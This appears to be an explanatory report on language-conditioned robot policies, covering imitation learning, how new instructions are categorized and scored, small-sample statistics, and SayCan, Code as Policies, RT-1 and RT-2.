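# Language-conditioned robot policies and how they handle new instructions

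## How a robot takes instructions, and what makes an instruction new

A language-conditioned robot policy is a learned controller that takes camera images and a sentence, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and outputs the robot's movements. A neural network learns individual chores from recordings of people steering robots by remote control, instead of being programmed for each one. Small systems of this kind existed by 2020, but the present boom dates from July 2023, according to Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, when Google announced RT-2, a robot controller made from a large model trained on web text and pictures.

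Suppose a kitchen counter with a sink holds a carrot, a knife, an empty plate and a pot lying on its side. Someone could ask the robot to put the carrot on the plate, put the knife on the plate, put the plate in the sink, or stand the pot upright. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) built their tests around these four chores in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*. All four requests are reasonable and the camera image is the same for each, so the robot can tell which movement is right only from the words.

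A robot that has learned only one chore doesn't need instructions. If every recording it learned from shows a carrot going onto a plate, it can do that well while ignoring anything a person says. *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2020) writes a single-task policy as π(a | s), the probability of an action a given the state s of the robot and its surroundings, and a language-conditioned policy as π(a | s, l), where l is the instruction. Adding l to a network's inputs is easy, but getting the robot's movements to depend on it is much harder.

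The rest of this report examines whether words alone can change a robot's task while leaving its physical skill intact. If a robot that grasps and carries objects for one purpose can do so for another when given only a new sentence, then its skill is separable from its purpose, at least for that robot and that kind of sentence. This is a narrow, testable idea related to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal.

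### The parts of the system

A policy is the learned function that maps what a robot senses, and in this report also an instruction, to the robot's next movements. An observation is what the robot senses at one moment. In *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a recent policy from the company Physical Intelligence, an observation consists of the images from up to four cameras and the positions of the robot's joints. A skill is a short physical behaviour such as grasping, wiping or opening a drawer. The embodiment is the particular robot body, with its arms, grippers and cameras. It matters because a movement that works for a small, light arm may be wrong for a long, heavy one.

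A demonstration is a recorded episode, usually of a person steering the robot, that serves as training data. Demonstrations are slow to make. Lee reports that for RT-2, Google built three test kitchens, bought 13 robots and had workers steer them through simple chores more than 130,000 times over 17 months. This is still a tiny amount of data compared with the text and pictures on the web, so most developers now start from a model already trained on web data.

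That starting point is a vision-language model (VLM), which is trained on web images and text and answers in text. A VLM shown the kitchen counter can name the vegetable but cannot pick it up. Developers train the VLM further to output robot movements, and the resulting policy is called a vision-language-action model (VLA). As *CLIP-RT* (2024) describes it, the VLA's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) start at the values the VLM ended with. Developers hope that what the VLM learned about carrots carries over and that the robot data has to teach only movement.

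Most VLAs predict a short sequence of future movements, called an action chunk, all at once. π0.7 predicts 50 steps at a time, which is one second of motion on most of its robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps, and then the policy predicts a new chunk from fresh images.

### Learning by imitation

Imitation learning trains the policy to do what the demonstrator did. The engineers cut each recording into moments, and each moment yields a triple: the observation o, the instruction l that labels the recording, and the action a that the person made the robot take. During training the computer feeds o and l to the policy and reads off the probability that the policy gives to a. It then adjusts the parameters, written θ, so that this probability goes up a little. It repeats this across the dataset D, many times over. The goal of the whole procedure is to make the average log-probability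 of the demonstrated actions as high as possible:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,\,l,\,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}(a \mid o, l)\right]$$

The logarithm punishes confident mistakes. If the policy gave the person's movement a probability of 0.9, that moment contributes −0.1 to the average; if it gave the movement 0.01, the moment contributes −4.6. (Real movements are continuous, and for the method that π0.7 uses to generate them, Ai and colleagues note that training raises an approximate lower bound on this quantity and not the quantity itself.)

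The policy learns how sentences relate to movements only from the labels on its recordings. Usually one sentence covers a whole recording, and a label like "clean the kitchen" barely specifies the next second of motion. *Multi-Granularity Language-Guided Imitation Learning via Instruction Decomposition* (2026) therefore cuts recordings at key moments and gives each piece its own sentence. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the TRI LBM Team at the Toyota Research Institute gave each of its own recordings six phrasings, one by a person and five by ChatGPT. When recordings from other laboratories had no label, the team used "do something useful", which probably teaches a policy little or nothing about language.

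The formula rewards matching the demonstrator and doesn't check whether the robot did what the sentence asked. The two usually coincide, because the demonstrator was following the sentence. But if the robot always does the same thing in a given scene in the training data, o already predicts a, and a policy that ignores the words scores as well as one that uses them. Ai and colleagues say that models trained on such data often ignore language and infer the task from what is in view, which is known as a scene shortcut.

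### Six kinds of new instruction

Gao and colleagues describe novelty by changing one thing about a base task and asking whether the change affects the picture, the words, the movements an expert would make, or any combination of these. Their scheme has 22 finer divisions, but this section uses six broader kinds. The examples below come from Gao and colleagues, from Ai and colleagues, and from Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who tested policies in simulation on variations of the carrot-and-plate chore in *From Intention to Execution*.

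| Kind | Familiar from training | New instruction | What is different | Example from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | "put carrot on plate" | "pick up the carrot and drop it off on the plate" | The words only | Fang and colleagues |
| New object | Putting a carrot on a plate | "put carrot on wheel" | The words, the picture and the details of the movement | Fang and colleagues |
| New scene | Tidying and wiping in other rooms | Tidying and wiping in kitchens and bedrooms absent from the data | The picture, and where the arm has to reach | Ai and colleagues |
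| New combination of skills | Picking things up, opening things | Load a sweet potato into an air fryer | Which skills go together, and in what order | Ai and colleagues |
| New movement | "pick bottle" | "rotate bottle" | The movement itself | Gao and colleagues |
| Contrary to the habit in the data | Dishes into the dish bin, trash into the trash bin | Dishes into the trash bin, trash into the dish bin | The destinations; the scene and the grasps are familiar | Ai and colleagues |

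The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. "Rotate bottle" is a new movement only if the training data contains no turning; if the robot has turned knobs, turning a bottle is closer to a new combination. In a new scene, the words may be familiar, but the robot has not carried them out in that room before. Rewordings range from synonyms to simple riddles. Fang and colleagues include "put rabbit's favorite vegetable on the plate", which requires the same movement as an instruction that names the vegetable, but also requires knowing a fact about rabbits.

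Instructions that go against habit are physically the easiest kind of new instruction, because the robot has gripped those plates and reached into those bins many times. If it fails to put a plate in the trash, lack of dexterity is an unlikely explanation, so these instructions most directly test whether words can redirect a skill. When an instruction requires a new movement, by contrast, a policy might interpret the sentence correctly and still fail because it has never learned the motion.

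A change of robot body is not on the list because the instruction stays the same when a different robot carries it out. Developers do test such changes. For example, Ai and colleagues report shirt-folding on a robot for which they had collected no laundry data.

### One kind of success does not predict another

A policy that copes with new objects may not cope with new verbs. Gao and colleagues tested a similar question. They added 55 variations to the four chores at the sink and ran each of three VLAs five times on all 59 conditions, for 885 trials. Then they computed how well a model's score on one type of variation predicted its score on another. A correlation of 1 would mean that models that do well on one type also do well on the other, and 0 would mean no relation.

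The average correlation was 0.84 for pairs of purely visual changes, such as a different sink colour and a different plate colour. It was 0.02 for pairs from different categories, such as a visual change and a change of wording, and −0.07 for pairs of wording changes. The researchers guess that wording changes call for different sorts of reasoning, since knowing which object is orange has little to do with recognising a paraphrase. Of the three models, OpenVLA was the best at knowing which object is orange but was still weak at other changes of wording.

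The exact numbers should carry little weight, because a correlation over so few models can take almost any value by chance, and five trials per condition is not many. The general result is believable because it fits how these systems are trained. Web data can teach a VLM that a zucchini is a vegetable, but it contains no recordings of this robot's arm gripping one. So a report that a policy "follows unseen instructions" is close to meaningless unless it specifies in what way the instructions were new.

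### What "unseen" means

An instruction is new only relative to a policy's training data, and for the largest policies nobody knows exactly what that data contains.

Ai and colleagues collected no demonstrations of cooking with an air fryer, yet π0.7 could load a sweet potato into one when a person talked it through the steps. *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, describes a long search for the source of this ability. The developers found two episodes from a home in which a robot closes an air fryer, one labeled "push the frying basket into the airfryer", and some related recordings in DROID, a public dataset from a different robot. They had not known this data was there, and none of it looked much like what the robot did in the tests. In their paper, Ai and colleagues concede that skills related to their "unseen" tasks may well appear elsewhere in the data, under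 another label or as an incidental part of another chore.

Researchers outside the company that trained a model have more trouble telling what is new to it. Fang and colleagues could not audit the private data behind π0, an earlier model from the same company, so they called an object new if it was missing from the public dataset they used for further training. At Toyota, the TRI LBM Team's own collection covered 532 tasks gathered over several years, so the team had to invent long chores to find tasks outside it, such as coring an apple, slicing it and wiping the knife. In that study, though, "unseen" means absent from the first stage of training. The policy still received demonstrations of the new chore before the test, so the study tests how fast a robot learns rather than how it handles a new instruction.

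Ai and colleagues reply that recombining familiar pieces is the essence of the ability they are after, and that it makes little practical difference whether a behaviour is truly new or a new combination. That is a fair answer for someone who wants a sweet potato cooked. It is less satisfying for understanding how skills and instructions relate, because a new combination and a new movement are evidence for different things, and without a searchable dataset a successful trial could be either.

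### How researchers score a trial

Two recurring measures are the success rate, which is the share of trials that the robot completes in full, and task progress, which is the average share of a task's steps that it completes. Under the scoring scheme in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), a robot that completes four of the six steps of stacking bowls and fails at the fifth scores 4/6, or 0.67, for progress, but the trial counts as a failure for the success rate.

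A progress score is useful because, as the TRI LBM Team argues, it distinguishes a policy that almost succeeds from one that does nothing, which a success rate does not. But laboratories score progress by different rules. *RoboChallenge* (2025), a shared test on real robots, deducts half a point for each retry, so a robot that finishes the job after many retries can get a very low progress score, while one that fails at the last step with no retries can get a high one. Scoring also depends on human judgment. The TRI LBM Team had people answer yes-or-no questions about each trial ("robot grasped the apple"). A second group rechecked about a quarter of the trials and disagreed with 6% of those answers, compared with 2% of the judgments of plain success or failure.

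A progress score can give a robot partial credit even when it ignores what is new in an instruction. Suppose the carrot usually goes on the plate in the training data, and the new instruction is to put it in the sink. A robot that picks up the carrot and puts it on the plate scores 50% for completing one of two steps, although the only new word in the instruction had no effect. Some researchers therefore score the choice of target separately. Fang and colleagues record whether the gripper ever comes close to the correct object, whatever happens afterwards, to distinguish choosing the wrong object from mishandling the right one.

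Absolute success rates are also hard to compare between studies. The TRI LBM Team says it could change its success rates by making the tasks easier or harder, and that it aimed for about 50% because differences between policies are easiest to see at that level. Comparing policies within one study, under the same conditions, is much more informative than comparing headline numbers from different studies.

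### What ten trials can show

According to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025), real-robot tests typically run only 10 to 60 trials per setting, because a person has to put everything back after each attempt and large policies run slowly. This makes the results more uncertain than most readers would guess.

Suppose a robot receives a new instruction ten times and succeeds seven times. The observed rate is 0.7. The true rate, the one that thousands of trials would reveal, could be quite different. A standard way to express this is the 95% Wilson interval, a range computed by a rule that captures the true rate in roughly 95 experiments out of 100. For an observed rate p̂ over n trials, with z = 1.96, its ends are

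$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With p̂ = 0.7 and n = 10, the numerator is 0.892 ± 0.343 and the denominator is 1.384, which gives a range from 0.40 to 0.89. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the same range among its intervals for every result out of ten. A robot with "70% success" over ten trials could therefore fail more often than it succeeds in the long run, or succeed almost nine times in ten. Doubling the number of trials, with 14 successes in 20, narrows the range only to between 0.48 and 0.85. Even a perfect ten out of ten is consistent with a true rate as low as 0.72.

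Comparing two policies is harder still, since both success rates are uncertain. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%), but there is still an 11% chance that the second policy is better. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that reliably telling a true success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7 takes about 356 trials per policy. Hardly anyone runs that many on a real robot. Toyota Research Institute, which ran 50 trials per task in its own study, warns on the study's web page that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

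Small tests can still establish large effects. Eight successes out of ten gives a range of 0.49 to 0.94 for the true success rate, and two out of ten gives 0.06 to 0.51, so the ranges barely overlap. Pooling results across tasks also helps. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark that runs ten trials per task, treats its score on any single task as a coarse indicator and relies on the total over all tasks, which is much steadier. Graded scores reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a gap between policies that took 80 trials to establish with pass-or-fail scoring but only 18 when the researchers scored progress.

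Snyder and colleagues explain that adding trials after an inconclusive result and running the same test again inflates the chance of a false finding, and they offer a method that allows researchers to analyze the data repeatedly. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that a claim about unfamiliar objects in general depends on how many objects the researchers tried, however many times they repeated each trial. A hundred trials with five new objects provide a lot of evidence about those five but rather little about a sixth. Similarly, a policy that obeys one new instruction fifty times has been tested on only one new instruction.

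## SayCan: a language model that chooses among fixed skills

SayCan is a robot control system that Google researchers built in 2022 from a large language model (LLM), trained on text, and a library of short skills that a robot could already perform. The LLM interprets the instruction and helps choose which skill runs next, and a separate controller for that skill moves the robot. Few developers would build it in quite this form today, but it is still the clearest example of separating the choice of what to do from the control of the robot's movements. This separation let the researchers change or measure either part alone.

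The SayCan researchers found that LLMs gave advice a robot couldn't act on. *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022) reports that when someone asked for help with a spilled drink, GPT-3 suggested trying a vacuum cleaner and FLAN, a Google model, apologised for the spill. Neither reply was much use to a kitchen robot with one arm and no vacuum cleaner.

### The selection rule

An LLM can assign a probability to each continuation in a fixed list, as well as write text of its own. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) uses this to restrict the LLM to skills the robot has. Each skill π in the library Π has a short description ℓ, such as "pick up the sponge". Given the instruction i, the LLM computes p(ℓ | i), the probability that the description is a useful next step. The LLM can't suggest using a vacuum cleaner, because no description mentions one.

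But the LLM receives no camera image, so it has no information about whether a sponge is within reach. That is the job of a value function, which takes the robot's current state s and the description, and estimates p(c | s, ℓ), the probability that the robot will complete the skill if it starts now. SayCan multiplies the two numbers for every skill and runs the skill with the highest product:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; p(\ell_{\pi} \mid i)\; p(c_{\pi} \mid s, \ell_{\pi})$$

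The multiplication is based on the assumption that a failed skill makes no progress. After the chosen skill runs, the program adds the skill's description to the text as a finished step and scores the whole library again. It stops when the top choice is "done".

The LLM needed examples to answer in this format. Its prompt was a dialogue containing 17 sample requests, each with a numbered plan. In a text-only trial on 50 instructions, the LLM produced a correct and properly ended plan 88% of the time with all 17 examples and 10% of the time with none.

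### A spilled drink in two steps

Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" while the robot stands at a counter with an apple on it and no sponge in view. The table below uses invented numbers and shows only four skills from a much longer list.

| Skill | Step 1: useful | Step 1: feasible | Step 1: product | Step 2: useful | Step 2: feasible | Step 2: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
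| "find a sponge" | 0.30 | 0.90 | **0.270** | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| "pick up the sponge" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.60 | 0.80 | **0.480** |
| "pick up the apple" | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.016 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| "done" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

In step 1, the LLM gives its highest score to picking up the sponge. The value function rates that as unlikely to work, since there is no sponge to grasp, so SayCan chooses "find a sponge" instead. The apple would be easy to pick up, but it wouldn't help with a spill. By step 2, the robot is in front of the sponge, and picking it up is now both useful and feasible. SayCan rules out finding a sponge again because the robot has just done that.

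In Ahn and colleagues' run, the robot then brought the sponge to the person and stopped. The person had to do the wiping because the library had no skill for it.

### Training the skills and the value functions

The picking skills came from imitation learning. Over 11 months, operators collected 68,000 demonstrations by controlling 10 robots. The team added 12,000 successful episodes, filtered from 276,000 recorded while the robots ran earlier policies autonomously.

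The value functions came from reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error to collect more reward. A value function estimates how much reward a policy will collect from a given state onward. Ahn and colleagues gave a reward of 1 at the end of a successful episode and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward equals the chance of success. A skill that works seven times in ten has a value of 0.7. The researchers treat these values as affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment allows an agent to do. They trained the value functions in a simulator and used another network to make the simulated images look more like camera pictures.

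In practice, SayCan followed the formula only roughly. The value function estimated whether the policy learned by trial and error would succeed, but the imitation policy moved the arm because it was more reliable. Raw values for picking ran from about 0.2 when the skill was impossible to 0.5 when it succeeded, so the team rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. The learned estimates mostly concerned picking things up. The robot navigated the kitchen with a conventional route planner that already had the objects' locations, and it put things down with a pre-planned motion that SayCan always scored as certain to succeed.

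### Planning success and execution success

The team tested SayCan on 101 instructions, with 15 objects and five locations, in a mock office kitchen where the robot's skills had been trained and in the real kitchen it was modelled on. A plan counted as a success if two of three human raters agreed that the chosen skills would fulfil the instruction, regardless of what the robot then did. An execution counted as a success if two of three raters who watched the robot agreed that it had done what the instruction asked. Each family in the table has 15 instructions, except the one that varies the starting situation, which has 11.

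| Family | Example | Mock: planned | Mock: executed | Real: planned | Real: executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | "Let go of the coke can" | 100% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Abstract nouns | "Bring me a fruit" | 67% | 47% | 60% | 40% |
| Abstract verbs | "Restock the rice chips on the far counter" | 100% | 93% | 93% | 73% |
| Explicit wording | "Move the rice chips to the far counter" | 93% | 87% | 93% | 47% |
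| Different starting situations | "Put the coke on the counter", with the can already in hand | 64% | 55% | 64% | 55% |
| Crowd-sourced | "My favorite drink is redbull, bring one" | 87% | 87% | 73% | 60% |
| Many steps | "How would you bring me two different sodas?" | 73% | 47% | 73% | 47% |
| All 101 | | 84% | 74% | 81% | 60% |

Most of these instructions are new only in their wording or in how they combine skills, since the objects and movements were already in the library. Nouns caused more trouble than verbs, which the researchers attribute to the system having to distinguish 20 objects and places but only six verbs. On long requests, the LLM often stopped early, after one item out of two. It also had trouble with negation, as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple, though asking it to write a short explanation before choosing helped with some of these requests. Ahn and colleagues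 trace 65% of the planning errors to the LLM and 35% to the value functions.

The gap between the planning and execution success rates is the share of requests where the robot had the right list of steps but couldn't carry them out. If every success followed a valid plan, the robot completed about 88% of its good plans in the mock kitchen and 74% in the real one. Planning success was 3 points lower in the real kitchen, which could easily be chance with 101 instructions, but execution success was 14 points lower, which probably isn't. The larger drop in execution makes sense because a different room changes little about the text the LLM works from, but it changes what the camera sees and where the arm has to go.

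The drawer skills are a more extreme case. The team added them later by putting their descriptions in the skill list, writing a simple feasibility rule and including a few examples in the prompt. SayCan planned all 21 drawer requests correctly, but the robot completed 33% of them. When it failed, it usually had not pulled the drawer open far enough or closed it fully.

This diagnosis is harder with a VLA, because there may be no written plan to check when the robot does the wrong thing.

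### Changing one part at a time

Because the LLM and the skills were separate, the team could replace the LLM without changing the skills. With PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, SayCan planned 84% of the instructions correctly and executed 74%. With FLAN, which has 137 billion, it planned 70% and executed 61%. Ahn and colleagues describe this as halving the errors. Planning errors did fall by about half, from 30% to 16%, but execution failures fell by only a third, from 39% to 26%. Using a better language model improved the robot's ability to fetch things without any new robot data.

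Removing the value functions cut PaLM's planning success from 84% to 67%. The loss was largest for instructions that started from different situations, where success fell from seven of 11 instructions (64%) to two (18%). The wording of these instructions is the least helpful for choosing the next step. FLAN's planning success fell further than PaLM's, from 70% with value functions to 38% without them, according to Ichter and Hausman.

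The most informative test of how SayCan separates skill from purpose removed the LLM. When the researchers fed each instruction directly to the imitation policy, it completed none of the 101, including those that asked for a single familiar skill in different words. When they matched each instruction to the most similar command the policy had trained on, the robot completed 60% of the single-skill requests and none of the other requests. The skills therefore responded to little besides their own labels, and nearly all of SayCan's flexibility with language came from the LLM.

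### The edge of the library

SayCan accepts any instruction but always scores the same fixed list of skills. If someone asks it to peel a carrot, it either runs the highest-scoring skill on that list or stops. Ahn and colleagues name the range and reliability of the skills as the system's main bottleneck. SayCan can follow reworded instructions and combine its skills in new ways, but it cannot produce a new movement, however well the LLM handles the request.

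SayCan can use the same grasping skill to clean up a spill or to fetch someone a snack, so at that level the skill is separate from its purpose. But the designers built in that separation, and every skill in the library is already a small task with its own fixed test of success. The results therefore don't show whether a network that learns skills and instructions together would keep them separate.

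### Inner Monologue and Code as Policies

Two follow-ups from Google in 2022 addressed different limitations of SayCan. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) focused on failed skills, because SayCan had no good way to react when a skill failed despite a high value. After each skill, the new system adds a line of text recording whether the skill worked and which objects are present, and the LLM uses it to plan the next step.

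Inner Monologue compared its system with SayCan over 120 trials in the kitchen, including some in which people deliberately made skills fail. SayCan completed 30.8% overall, and Inner Monologue completed 60.4% with both kinds of feedback. SayCan's figure is far below its earlier 74%, largely because of the disrupted trials. On disrupted tasks that combined moving around with handling objects, SayCan never succeeded and Inner Monologue succeeded 75% of the time. People supplied the lists of objects, so Inner Monologue was not fully automatic.

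Feedback also lets the planner change its approach. In one demonstration, when a person said a block was too heavy to lift, the LLM proposed finding a lighter one. But feedback only helps the planner make better use of the same skill library. Huang and colleagues concede that better reasoning can't overcome the limits of the low-level skills.

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) relaxes SayCan's restriction to fixed skills by having the LLM write a short program that calls functions for seeing and moving. SayCan would need a skill for moving a coke can a bit to the right, whereas a program can read the gripper's position after the grasp, add ten centimetres and send the gripper there. The program can also contain loops and conditions, so the robot can, for example, move right until an apple comes into view.

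In a simulated tabletop test with coloured blocks and bowls, this approach's programs completed 80% of multi-step tasks with unfamiliar instructions and details. An LLM planning in ordinary sentences completed 64%, and CLIPort, a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations, completed none. On unfamiliar tasks that needed geometry, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, the programs completed 62% and CLIPort almost none. CLIPort did better on familiar geometric tasks, completing 97% against the programs' 89%, so the programs' advantage was specifically on unfamiliar tasks.

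The robot can therefore make some new movements, if a program can calculate them from positions and speeds, but someone still has to supply the function for grasping. Liang and colleagues note that the programs could adjust only a handful of settings, and that "build a house with the blocks" would probably be too hard for them. Their method also assumes that every instruction is feasible, whereas SayCan estimates whether each skill is likely to succeed.

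### Replacing the fixed library

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of this success came from functions that people had written. It tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, and success fell as more basic functions replaced the convenient ready-made ones. Repeated attempts made up for much of the loss. Using only basic functions, a system that could check the result of each program, revise it and reuse code from earlier successes matched or beat programs written by human experts on four of the seven tasks.

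Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, combine program writing with something close to SayCan's loop. One AI agent writes the tools, each of which is a complete motion such as picking up an object and placing it. Another agent chooses a tool, looks at the result, and chooses again. With the same tools, two agents succeeded in 56% of simulated episodes when they decided after every call, and in 24% when they wrote the whole program in advance. Each method was tested on 50 episodes, enough to make a gap of this size credible. Choosing one step at a time has held up well, but the library is no longer fixed. For a new task, the tool-writing agent writes or revises a tool with some human guidance, and nobody collects demonstrations. Physically difficult tasks are still a problem, and none of the four agents tested with these tools folded clothes successfully more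 than 40% of the time.

The strongest general-purpose agents show a gap that resembles SayCan's. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let agents control simulated robots by any method they chose. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 34% of 456 hard tasks when it had only the robot's sensors and, in most tasks, no chance to start over. On the 391 tasks also run with full access to the simulator and unlimited resets, it solved 77% with that help and 30% without it. The agent can often find a motion that works if it can rehearse with exact information, but it does much worse when it has to get things right from camera images. The researchers left out tasks they judged easy, so little can be inferred from these rates about ordinary chores.

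SayCan's split between planning and movement survives in current systems. Gemini Robotics ER 2, for example, plans multi-step tasks and passes the movements to a VLA (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*), and π0.7 can take its steps from a separate high-level policy. Google DeepMind (2026) also tests whether its planner can predict if a task is possible, which SayCan used its value functions to estimate. The important difference is that SayCan's planner had to pick from a list of skills, while a planner paired with a VLA can send any instruction it can put into words. What the robot can do then depends on how well the VLA follows sentences it wasn't trained on.

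## RT-2: a web-trained model that outputs robot movements

RT-2, a VLA that Google DeepMind built in 2023, outputs the robot's movements as text. Unlike SayCan, it has no list of skills to choose from. One network both interprets the instruction and controls the arm, so the same parameters hold what it learned from the web and what it learned about movement. The open VLA in *OpenVLA* (2024) later beat RT-2's successor overall on 17 tasks, and π0.7 has since done chores for which its developers collected no demonstrations.

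RT-2 is still worth studying because the paper compares it with RT-1, a policy trained on the same robot recordings but without web-scale images and text. Although the two models also differ greatly in size, the comparison remains one of the clearest measures of what web training adds to a robot.

### RT-1 and new pairings of verb and object

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *RT-1*, trained a 35-million-parameter network on about 130,000 demonstrations of 744 instructions. Most instructions combined one of a few verbs with one or two objects, as in "move pepsi can near rxbar blueberry". Three times a second, RT-1 took the six latest camera images and the instruction and output one movement. RT-1 also relied on some outside data, because its image-processing part had first been trained to classify photographs and a ready-made encoder turned the instruction into numbers. RT-2 used far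 more outside data, including a billion or so captioned web images.

RT-1 succeeded in 97% of trials on instructions from its training data and 76% on instructions held back from training. Two earlier designs trained on the same recordings, Gato and BC-Z, succeeded in 52% and 19% of trials on the held-back instructions. SayCan's imitation policy had originally used the BC-Z design. On 15 long requests in an unfamiliar kitchen, SayCan completed 67% with RT-1 and 13% with BC-Z, although it planned equally well with both.

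The 76% is less impressive than it sounds because every verb and object in the held-back instructions also appeared in the training data, just not together. RT-1 did much worse with objects that were missing from its real recordings. It succeeded in 23% of trials on simple instructions with these objects, mostly picking them up, and in 7% on other instructions, such as moving one next to an apple. The team then added simulated episodes of a robot picking up the same objects. Success rose to 87% on the instructions the simulation covered and to 33% on the others, which still had no real or simulated examples. So practice at picking up an object helped somewhat with instructions that paired it with a different verb.

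For RT-1, variety in the training data mattered more than quantity. Removing a quarter of the tasks while keeping 97% of the episodes lowered the average score on unfamiliar conditions from 73% to 54%, almost as much as removing half the episodes. Brohan and colleagues conclude that RT-1 can follow instructions that combine familiar concepts in new ways but can't produce a completely new motion.

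### How a movement becomes text

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers from a fixed vocabulary. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) turns movements into tokens too, so it can use a VLM without adding new parts.

Eight numbers describe each movement. One is a flag for ending the episode, three give the change in the gripper's position, three give the change in its rotation, and the last sets how far the gripper opens. (Lee describes the position numbers as coordinates to move to, but they are displacements from wherever the gripper is now.) Apart from the flag, each number v has a range, from v_min to v_max, which the developers divide into 256 equal bins numbered 0 to 255. The bin number k replaces the original value:

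$$k = \min\left(255,\; \left\lfloor 256 \cdot \frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}} \right\rfloor\right)$$

Suppose the gripper should move 2 cm forward and 1 cm down, turn 3 degrees, and stay three-quarters open. The ranges in this example are invented.

| Slot | Movement | Range | Calculation | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue or stop | Continue | | | 1 |
| Forward | 2 cm | −5 to 5 cm | 256 × 7/10 = 179.2 | 179 |
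| Sideways | 0 cm | −5 to 5 cm | 256 × 5/10 = 128 | 128 |
| Up | −1 cm | −5 to 5 cm | 256 × 4/10 = 102.4 | 102 |
| Roll | 0° | −15 to 15° | 256 × 15/30 = 128 | 128 |
| Pitch | 0° | −15 to 15° | 256 × 15/30 = 128 | 128 |
| Yaw | 3° | −15 to 15° | 256 × 18/30 = 153.6 | 153 |
| Gripper opening | 75% | 0 to 100% | 256 × 75/100 = 192 | 192 |

The model's answer for this movement is "1 179 128 102 128 128 153 192". The 1 presumably means "continue", since every published sample begins with it. Chebotar and Yu (2023) give a string of the same form, "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217", in the announcement that accompanied the paper. To move the arm, software converts each number back into a distance or an angle. With these ranges, a position bin is 0.4 mm wide, so using the middle of the bin gives an error of at most 0.2 mm, which hardly matters when moving a can.

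Each training example consists of a camera image, a question and an answer. The question is what action the robot should take to carry out the instruction, and the answer is the string of numbers. The developers used two VLMs, PaLI-X and PaLM-E. PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. PaLM-E did not, so they overwrote its 256 least-used tokens. When RT-2 controls a robot, the software blocks every token that isn't a valid movement.

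The training goal is the imitation formula from the first section. The log-probability of a movement is now the sum of the log-probabilities of its eight tokens, each predicted from the ones before it:

$$\log \pi_{\theta}(a \mid o, l) = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \log p_{\theta}(t_j \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{j-1}, o, l)$$

This treats the bins as unrelated symbols. If the demonstrator's movement falls in bin 179, a prediction of 180 is treated as no better than any other wrong bin. But the policy can give high probability to two quite different movements, such as passing a bottle on the left or on the right, without averaging them and hitting the bottle. This seems to help a lot. In RT-1, replacing the bins with a single bell curve for each number reduced success on instructions held back from training from 76% to 43%.

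The largest RT-2 model, with 55 billion parameters, ran in a data centre and produced only one to three movements per second. *FAST* (2025) reports that predictions from binned tokens get worse as movements become more frequent, because each token is so similar to the one before. At 50 movements per second, with seven numbers each, one second of motion would take 350 tokens. FAST compresses whole chunks of movement instead. *ActionPiece* (2026) treats RT-2's scheme as the simple starting point for a family of newer ones.

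### Training on web data and robot data together

RT-2 continues training the VLM on its original captions and picture questions while adding robot recordings, a method called co-fine-tuning. Robot data made up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and two-thirds for PaLM-E. Keeping the web data was meant to prevent the model from gradually losing its broader knowledge, since the robot recordings came only from kitchens and their labels covered just seven kinds of skill.

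### Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms

Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials in all. They compared RT-2 with RT-1 and with three policies that use outside data in more limited ways. R3M and VC-1 start from image encoders trained on large collections of pictures or video. In MOO, a VLM marks the target object in the camera image, and a policy like RT-1 then moves the robot. All the policies learned from the same robot recordings. The table gives success rates in percent, including separate rates for the easier and harder versions of each unfamiliar condition.

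| Policy | Seen tasks | New objects (easy / hard) | New backgrounds (easy / hard) | New environments (easy / hard) | Average of the new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 45 | 32 / 14 | 13 / 9 | 0 / 2 | 12 |
| VC-1 | 63 | 34 / 10 | 13 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| RT-1 | 92 | 31 / 43 | 71 / 9 | 26 / 14 | 32 |
| MOO | 75 | 58 / 48 | 38 / 41 | 19 / 3 | 35 |
| RT-2 (PaLI-X, 55 billion) | 91 | 70 / 62 | 96 / 48 | 63 / 35 | 62 |
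| RT-2 (PaLM-E, 12 billion) | 93 | 84 / 76 | 75 / 71 | 36 / 33 | 62 |

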